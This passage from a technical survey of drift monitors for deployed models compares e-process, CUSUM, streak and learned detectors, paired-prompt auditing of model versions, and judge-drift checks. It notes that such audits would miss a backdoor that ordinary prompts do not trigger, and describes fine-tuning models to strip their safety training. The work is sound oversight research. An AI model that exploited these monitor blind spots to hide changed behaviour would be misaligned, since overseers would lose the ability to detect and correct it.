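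It is better to divide the unit among gamblers who start at different times. If the gambler who starts at observation τ gets 1/(τ(τ + 1)) of a unit, all the stakes add up to 1. The gambler who starts just after the 10,000 healthy replies has about one hundred-millionth of a unit, but needs only about 800 replies to turn it into 20. The delay now grows with the logarithm of the healthy period. A CUSUM with a mean time to false alarm of 127,550 replies would still be faster, taking 255 replies.

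GLIDE's own monitor doesn't need a specific alternative, because it averages the winnings from bets of many sizes, but it has a different source of delay. It tests whether the average error rate over the whole monitoring period has passed a limit chosen by the operator. After 100 days at 2%, a rise to 6% would take more than 33 days to bring that average above a limit of 3%, even with no statistical uncertainty. GLIDE acknowledges that the delay grows with the length of the stable period, and suggests averaging over recent batches only.

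### PITMonitor

*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) presents PITMonitor, which monitors a forecasting model's calibration for changes. It computes the probability integral transform of each observation and ranks the result among all the values so far, so it doesn't need to assume that the model was calibrated to begin with. If nothing has changed and the values are independent, every rank is equally likely. The monitor converts the rank to a number between 0 and 1, with a small random adjustment to make it exactly uniform.

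The monitor then bets on where the next number will fall. It divides the range into 100 bins and counts how many earlier numbers fell in each, starting with a count of 1 per bin. The payout eₜ for a bin is 100 times its share of the total count. At first every payout is 1, so the monitor can't win or lose anything. If a change later makes high ranks more common, the counts in the upper bins grow and bets on them become profitable. The monitor updates the counts only after each bet, which keeps the bets fair.

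The total is

Mₜ = eₜ × (Mₜ₋₁ + wₜ)

where wₜ is 1/(t(t + 1)), the stake of the gambler who starts at time t. The monitor raises an alarm when Mₜ reaches 20, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. If wₜ were 1 instead, the formula would describe gamblers who each bring a full unit, and a threshold of 20 would guarantee only a mean time to false alarm of at least 20 observations.

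Farran tested the monitor on a standard artificial benchmark called FriedmanDrift. A neural network learned from 10,000 observations to predict a number and its uncertainty. Each of 10,000 test streams had 2,500 observations before a change and 2,500 after it. In one scenario, the whole relationship between inputs and output changed suddenly, and in another it changed gradually over 500 observations. In the third, the change affected only some regions of the input and spread to more in three steps. The table gives false alarms before the change and average delays for the detected changes.

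| Detector | False alarms | Delay, sudden | Delay, gradual | Delay, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 77 | 189 | 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 27 | 27 | 115 |
| HDDM_A | 6.0% | 60 | 168 | 2,032 |
| DDM | 9.2% | 405 | 666 | 2,050 |

PITMonitor detected the change in 96.2% of streams in every scenario, missing it only where it had already raised a false alarm. HDDM_A and DDM, which track error rates, detected the local change in only 52.5% and 22.0% of streams. The other four detectors raised false alarms in at least 90% of streams, and one of them, a CUSUM variant called Page–Hinkley, did so in 99.6%. Farran ran these six detectors with the software's default settings, so Page–Hinkley's result shows that its defaults were unsuitable here, not that CUSUM is a poor method.

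ADWIN, which compares older and newer data in a window of varying length, had fewer false alarms than PITMonitor and detected drift sooner in all three scenarios. Farran points out that ADWIN's low false-alarm rate was measured over only 2,500 observations and is not guaranteed for longer periods. The distinction is fair, but an operator who expects drift within weeks may reasonably prefer the faster detector.

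The local scenario is the most worrying when monitoring deployed models, because many real faults begin in a small share of traffic. Here PITMonitor raised its alarm, on average, in the last third of the period after the change. Its estimate of when the change began was off by an average of 1,839 observations, compared with 1.2 for sudden changes, because the estimate tended to fall in the strongest phase of the change rather than the first.

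Two parts of the design slow detection. Later gamblers start with smaller stakes, so one who starts after 2,500 healthy observations must multiply the stake by about 125 million to raise the alarm alone. The ranking also adapts to drift, as a baseline that keeps learning does. As more observations from after the change join the comparison group, new ones look less unusual, and a weak change may become undetectable before the evidence reaches the threshold. Farran suggests using fewer bins or resetting the counts periodically when a long stable period is likely.

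An alarm may also mean that calibration has improved, since the monitor reacts to any change. The operator has to compare the values before and after the alarm to see which way they moved. The guarantee requires independent values from an unchanging distribution, a condition the benchmark met by design before each change. A related monitor fired on every one of Han and Qu's clean runs, which shows how much can depend on this condition.

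Farran also warns that brief faults may not trigger an alarm and suggests adding a faster detector for them. The 5% bound would then no longer cover the combined system.

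## What trials on language models have found

Most of the delays calculated so far assume that scores follow a known distribution, and real model output may not. Four recent trials suggest how monitors behave in practice, although one of them simulates simple decision rules instead of language models. None of the trials includes a streak rule, and the closest thing to a single-observation test in the language-model trials is a rolling z-test with a badly chosen level. The trials are more informative about which scores to give a monitor and how to interpret its alarms.

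### The same prompts for both models

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) compares a current model with an approved earlier version by sending both the same prompts. Because the auditor chooses the prompts, a change in users' requests can't cause an alarm.

A scoring function rates each answer from 0 to 1. A small neural network, trained on earlier pairs of scores, then gives each new score a value φ, which is high if the score looks typical of the approved version. If the two scores are b for the approved version and b′ for the current one, the auditor multiplies a running total by

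1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)

If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is 1, so the total is an e-process. The auditor raises an alarm when the total reaches 20, which limits the chance of a false alarm to the usual 5%.

The main trial measured toxicity with Perspective API, a tool that estimates what share of readers would find a text toxic. Richter and colleagues trained small versions of Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral on unsafe answers to undo their safety training, producing ten altered versions of each. They tested every altered version against its original 48 times, with up to 2,000 prompts per test. For Llama 3, even the versions closest to the original triggered an alarm in almost 80% of tests. The test needed fewer prompts, often a few hundred, to detect versions that had changed more.

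The researchers measured false alarms by comparing each original model with itself, using different random seeds. In one set of 72 tests with up to 4,000 prompts each, the betting test gave one false alarm. An ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5% level, repeated after every 25 prompts, gave four, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The repeated test's low false alarm rate is more surprising. Checking an average of 160 times at the 5% level as data accumulate would normally give a false alarm in about 40% of tests. The shared prompts may explain the low rate. A prompt that draws a toxic answer from one copy of a model will often draw one from the other, so the two sets of scores are more alike than independent samples would be.

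Shared prompts would also help a streak test. If nothing has changed, each version is equally likely to give the higher-scoring answer to any prompt, whatever the distribution of scores, so the auditor doesn't have to estimate a median or a tail. If the auditor ignores ties and each model answers every prompt in a fresh conversation, the results are like tosses of a fair coin, even when the prompts resemble each other. Eight wins in a row for the current version would then take an average of 510 pairs of answers to occur by chance, as the formula gives.

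The streak test would still waste evidence. If drift raised the current version's chance of winning to 60%, eight wins in a row would take 146 pairs on average. A running bet on 60% would take about as long, roughly 150 pairs, to reach 20 times its starting value. But without drift, the bet has at most a 5% chance of ever giving a false alarm, while the streak test gives one every 510 pairs on average.

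The method requires continued access to the approved version, which a provider may have withdrawn. The auditor could store that version's answers in advance, but should compare each stored answer only once. Otherwise, an answer that happened to score unusually low would lose repeatedly, and the comparisons would no longer be independent.

Fixed prompts also limit what the auditor can find. Richter and colleagues say their test is not designed for highly isolated changes, such as a backdoor that ordinary prompts don't trigger. It would also miss a decline like the one in the Qwen2-VL-2B experiment, where the model stayed the same and the requests became harder. An operator who cares about users' results has to monitor real traffic as well.

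### How much change to allow

Almost any update changes a model's answers slightly, and a sensitive test will eventually detect the change. Richter and colleagues therefore add a tolerance, ε, and divide every multiplier by e^ε. Suppose the network's bets would increase the logarithm of the total by an average of 0.01 per prompt. Without a tolerance, the total reaches 20 after about 300 prompts. With ε at 0.0038, the net gain falls to 0.0062 per prompt, and the total takes about 480 prompts to reach 20. If the gain before the tolerance is applied is smaller than ε, the total tends to shrink.

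The tolerance is a distance between two distributions of scores. This distance is the largest average value of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any network φ of the chosen kind could achieve. Few operators could choose such a number directly, so Richter and colleagues measure the distance produced by a change they consider harmless and use that as the tolerance.

In one trial, researchers set a tolerance of 0.0038 based on a harmless change to Llama 3's sampling settings, including a higher temperature, which makes word choice more random. They then trained five copies of the model on groups of ordinary tasks, such as translation and writing code, and toxicity increased. The copy trained on a group that included stereotype detection became more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. With tolerances near 0.0038, all 24 tests of each copy raised an alarm. Alarms became rare as the tolerance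 approached a copy's estimated distance from the original.

For one copy, three of the 24 tests raised an alarm at tolerances that should have permitted the change. This is only weak evidence against the guarantee, since a true false-alarm rate of 5% would produce three or more alarms about 12% of the time. The estimated distance could also be wrong. In a separate check, estimates for two altered models kept rising as the network was trained on more data, up to the full set of prompts. A tolerance measured on a small sample may therefore mean something different in a longer test.

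The translation trial shows how much the result depends on the harmless change used to set the tolerance. Translations were scored with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised the average score of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 from 0.168 to 0.177, and the tolerance was set to the distance between those two sets of scores. Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, scored 0.297. Comparing it with Llama 3 under plain prompts raised an alarm within 100 prompts in nearly all of 32 tests, although switching to Aya-23-8B was an improvement.

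The same procedure detected no difference with larger models. Worked examples raised the score of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 from 0.079 to 0.121, so the tolerance was about eight times as large. Aya-23-35B scored 0.123, 55% better than Llama 3's 0.079 with plain prompts, but ten tests of up to 600 prompts raised no alarm. The distance is the same in both directions, so a test with this tolerance could also miss a fall from 0.123 to 0.079. Operators should convert a tolerance back to the original score before accepting it.

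The simple tests can have a tolerance too. Suppose the operator in the example of 200 replies a day with a 2% failure rate would accept 3%. A model failing at 3% would set off the single-day alarm at 14 failures once every 322 days on average. To keep the daily chance of a false alarm below 0.1% even at 3%, the operator has to raise the cut-off to 16. Detecting a rise to 6% then takes about seven days on average instead of three. For a streak test, the operator could count observations above the median expected at the worst acceptable rate instead of the baseline median.

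### Has the model changed, or the judge?

A tolerance helps little if the judge model producing the scores has changed. *Who Drifted* proposes checking the judge against anchors, which are examples graded by humans. The current judge regularly regrades an anchor, and an e-process tracks the gap between its grades and the human ones. Changes in the monitored product can't affect the anchors, so a lasting change in the gap suggests that the judge has changed.

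The trial used two public datasets, each with 1,498 items that people had graded. One contains assistant replies graded on five criteria, such as helpfulness, and the other summaries graded on four. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, with any change starting at item 300, and each experiment had 60 runs. The main setup had 200 anchors and graded one of them after every five items.

Replacing the original judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash raised grades by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Telling the original judge to be stricter lowered most grades, by up to 0.15 for replies and 0.23 for summaries. A third, artificial change lowered grades by 0.25.

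Three detectors received the same anchor grades. The table shows the share of runs in which each detected the change and, in brackets, the median delay in items.

| Detector | Dataset | False alarms without drift | Lenient judge | Strict judge | Artificial shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-process | Replies | 3% | 97% (498) | 97% (370) | 97% (120) |
| E-process | Summaries | 3% | 83% (555) | 100% (205) | 100% (140) |
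| Rolling z-test | Replies | 75% | 73% (130) | 73% (138) | 73% (40) |
| Rolling z-test | Summaries | 67% | 83% (168) | 83% (72) | 83% (50) |
| Page–Hinkley | Replies | 8% | 8% (555) | 65% (530) | 100% (295) |
| Page–Hinkley | Summaries | 3% | 40% (550) | 100% (248) | 100% (165) |

The z-test compared the average gap in a recent window with the original gap. It repeated this comparison at the 5% level after every anchor grade, so it had 240 chances to raise a false alarm in each stream. On replies, it raised an alarm before the change in 16 of the 60 runs and after it in the other 44. Some of those 44 alarms were probably also due to chance, so the test's short delays are weak evidence that it detects changes quickly.

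This is a fair criticism of the z-test as people often use it, but the main fault is the significance level. Even with independent observations, a single-observation test at the 5% level gives a false alarm every 20 observations on average. A level of 1 in 2,400 for each check would have kept the overall chance of a false alarm below 10%, provided the calculated tail probabilities were right. The trial doesn't show how well a test at that level would have detected the changes.

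Page–Hinkley, a CUSUM variant, did badly with default settings in Farran's benchmark. Here its threshold was instead set using 60 separate streams without drift, with a target of 10% false alarms. It met that target, but on replies it detected the lenient judge in only 8% of runs, the same as its false-alarm rate. The e-process did much better without the extra streams.

The e-process detected the lenient judge more often when it had more anchor grades. With 50 anchors and one grade every 20 items (45 grades after the change), it detected the judge in 7% of runs on both datasets. With 150 anchors and one grade every eight items, it did so in 62% of runs on replies and 38% on summaries.

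A rough calculation suggests that pairing would help here too. The lenient judge gave 36% of replies a different helpfulness grade from the original judge, and the average rose by 0.064. If each changed grade moved by one step on the five-point scale, about 85% of the changes were upwards. An operator who compared the two judges' grades for each anchor, ignoring ties, would see eight rises in a row after about 48 anchor grades. The e-process took about 100. This comparison favours the streak test, which watches only one criterion in one direction and has a weaker false-alarm guarantee. Still, it seems better to detect a change in a judge by comparing its grades with its own earlier ones than with people's, because people's disagreements with the judge add noise.

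### Which alarm comes first

A change in the judge can make the product appear to get worse, so the system in *Who Drifted* must identify which of the two changed as well as detect changes in the judge. In the product monitor, a cheap judge grades every item and the better judge grades a sample, 30% in the main setup. The monitor keeps a separate e-process for each combination of topic and criterion. If the anchors raise an alarm before the product monitor does, or within a set number of items after it does, the system attributes the change to the judge. Otherwise, it attributes the change to the product.

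The system's verdict therefore depends on how quickly each of the two monitors reacts. When the judge became stricter and the waiting period was 50 items, the system wrongly attributed the change to the product in 10 of 60 runs on replies. Extending the wait to 300 items reduced this to 3. On summaries, where the judge's change was larger and the anchors reacted sooner, the longer wait reduced the errors from 3 to 0. With only 50 anchors and one grade every 20 items, the system wrongly attributed the artificial shift in the judge to the product in 48 of 60 runs on replies and 58 of 60 on summaries.

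The product may have changed too, even when the verdict is "judge". *Who Drifted* counts "judge" as the correct answer when both have changed, because the product's grades are no longer reliable. An operator who stopped investigating at that point would miss a real decline in the product. The natural next step is to have people, or the old judge if it is still available, grade a sample of recent replies.

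A more lenient judge can hide a real decline in the product. An increase of 0.064 in helpfulness grades, for example, could mask a real fall of the same size. The more lenient judge never caused the system to blame the product wrongly, but it couldn't have, because the product monitor responds only to falling grades.

When only the product got worse, the system identified the cause in 41 of 60 runs on replies and 56 of 60 on summaries. The decline affected one criterion in one topic, so it was essential to monitor each topic separately. On replies, a version that combined all topics never detected the milder decline at any of the three sampling rates tested. The version that monitored topics separately detected it in 73% of runs when the better judge graded 30% of items. Combining topics dilutes a decline in one of them, and the same effect made OpenAI's goblins and Anthropic's routing bug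 hard to see in overall figures.

The main setup cost about 64% as much as having the better judge grade everything. The experiments reused stored grades, so an unchanged judge always repeated its grades exactly and the original gap contained no random error. Real judges would be less predictable. The anchors may also become outdated if people's standards change. The anchor monitor combines all topics, so it could be slow to detect a judge that had changed on only one, such as code.

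### Learning what to test

Anchors and paired prompts require someone to choose a score in advance. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor that learns what to measure as data arrive. Before each new observation, it estimates when a change might have happened and trains a classifier to distinguish observations before that point from those after it. It then bets that the next observation will resemble the later group.

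To keep the bets roughly fair, the monitor needs to know how healthy observations would score on the latest classifier, f. It estimates this from a separate calibration set of 30 healthy examples. The return r on observation X is f(X) minus the average of f over those examples, and the running total is

Mₜ = (1 + Mₜ₋₁)(1 + ½rₜ)

The formula is the same as PITMonitor's, except that every new gambler starts with a full unit. With an alarm threshold of 1,000, the average time to a false alarm should therefore be at least 1,000 observations.

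This guarantee is only approximate, but it becomes exact as the calibration set grows. With 30 examples, the standard error of a rate near 50% is about 9 percentage points, which is large enough to cause trouble in a monitor that always measures the same thing. Zhou and colleagues still found that false alarms were well controlled in their simulations. One likely reason is that, when nothing has changed, the classifier picks up different chance patterns over time, so errors in the calibration set don't always push the total in the same direction.

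One version of the method represents each text or image as an embedding, a list of numbers that captures its content, and trains the classifier on those numbers. Another asks a language model to describe each observation in key phrases, finds groups of phrases that have become more or less common, and turns them into yes/no questions. A combined version averages the running totals of the two. The comparison methods used fixed scores, such as the distance from the average embedding of healthy observations.

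In a stream of real restaurant reviews, the experimenters raised the share that mentioned ambiance from 52% to 88%. The version that wrote questions was the fastest practical method at detecting the change, and only slightly slower than a method given the true difference between the two groups of embeddings. It soon generated a question about whether a review mentioned the restaurant's ambiance or atmosphere. A fixed score designed to detect texts about ambiance was slow, apparently because its sample texts did not closely match how real reviews would change.

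Once someone knows what to count, even a streak test can detect this change quickly. A streak of eight reviews that mention ambiance takes an average of 388 reviews to appear at the original rate and 15 at the new one. The hard part is knowing to count mentions of ambiance. Finding a pattern and testing it on the same reviews would use the data twice. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by making each bet before seeing the observation that settles it.

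In two trials with photographs of birds, the experimenters increased the share with yellow bills from 17% to 64% in one and the share with white crowns from 30% to 95% in the other. The combined version detected the change fastest in both trials, followed by the version that wrote questions.

The most realistic trial involved an AI scribe, software that drafts clinical notes, at the University of California, San Francisco. It used drafts and doctors' edits from the rheumatology department in the 60 days before and after a known model update. All the versions that learned what to measure detected the update faster than the fixed scores. This time the combined version and the one based on embeddings were fastest, probably because the update changed the whole structure of the notes.

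The questions were slower but helped explain the alarm. After the update, doctors made fewer edits to reorganise notes or remove unnecessary text, and many rheumatologists said the notes had improved. A monitor that tested only for an increase in edits would have missed this change, which may suit an operator who cares only about harmful changes. Zhou and colleagues warn that the language model may identify something that merely coincided with the real cause, so an expert still has to interpret its questions.

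Each version that used a language model had only 30 runs. The guarantee also assumes independent observations, so this monitor needs a null run as much as the others do.

### When harmless actions change first

Another way to avoid choosing one score is to compare how often an AI system takes each action with how often it is expected to. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) tested this in a simulation meant to represent AI agents at a bank. The agents were simple decision rules, so the results are not direct evidence about language models.

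Each run had 300 steps, with 400 decisions per step in eight categories, one of which was prohibited. Prohibited actions made up about 1% of decisions at first, and a violation occurred when they exceeded 10%. One monitor tracked only the share of prohibited actions, while the other used the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the observed and expected category frequencies. This divergence is the average of the Kullback–Leibler divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint. It is zero when the distributions match and rises to ln 2 when they have no category in common.

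The experimenters set both monitors to give false alarms in at most 5% of runs without drift. In the runs with drift, the mix of permitted actions changed for 70 steps before prohibited actions began to increase. Both monitors distinguished drifting runs from healthy ones perfectly. The monitor that compared all eight categories raised the alarm a median of 65 steps before the violation, compared with 12 steps for the one that tracked the share of prohibited actions.

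The order of events largely determined this result, because a monitor of prohibited actions had nothing to detect during the first 70 steps. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that comparing all the frequencies can give an earlier warning when permitted actions change first.

If prohibited actions changed first, the simple count would probably do better. A rise from 1% to 4% would increase the expected count from 4 to 16 per step, which a single-observation test should detect within a step or two. Comparing all eight categories would also include chance variation in the other seven, which makes a small rise in one category harder to see.

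An operator who doesn't know whether the rate of prohibited actions or the mix of permitted ones will change first can run both monitors and divide the acceptable number of false alarms between them. The two alarms call for different responses, because a rise in prohibited actions is a problem in itself, whereas a change in the mix of permitted ones may only mean that customers have started asking for different things. To check whether the system itself has changed, the operator can run a fixed set of test cases through both the current system and the approved version.
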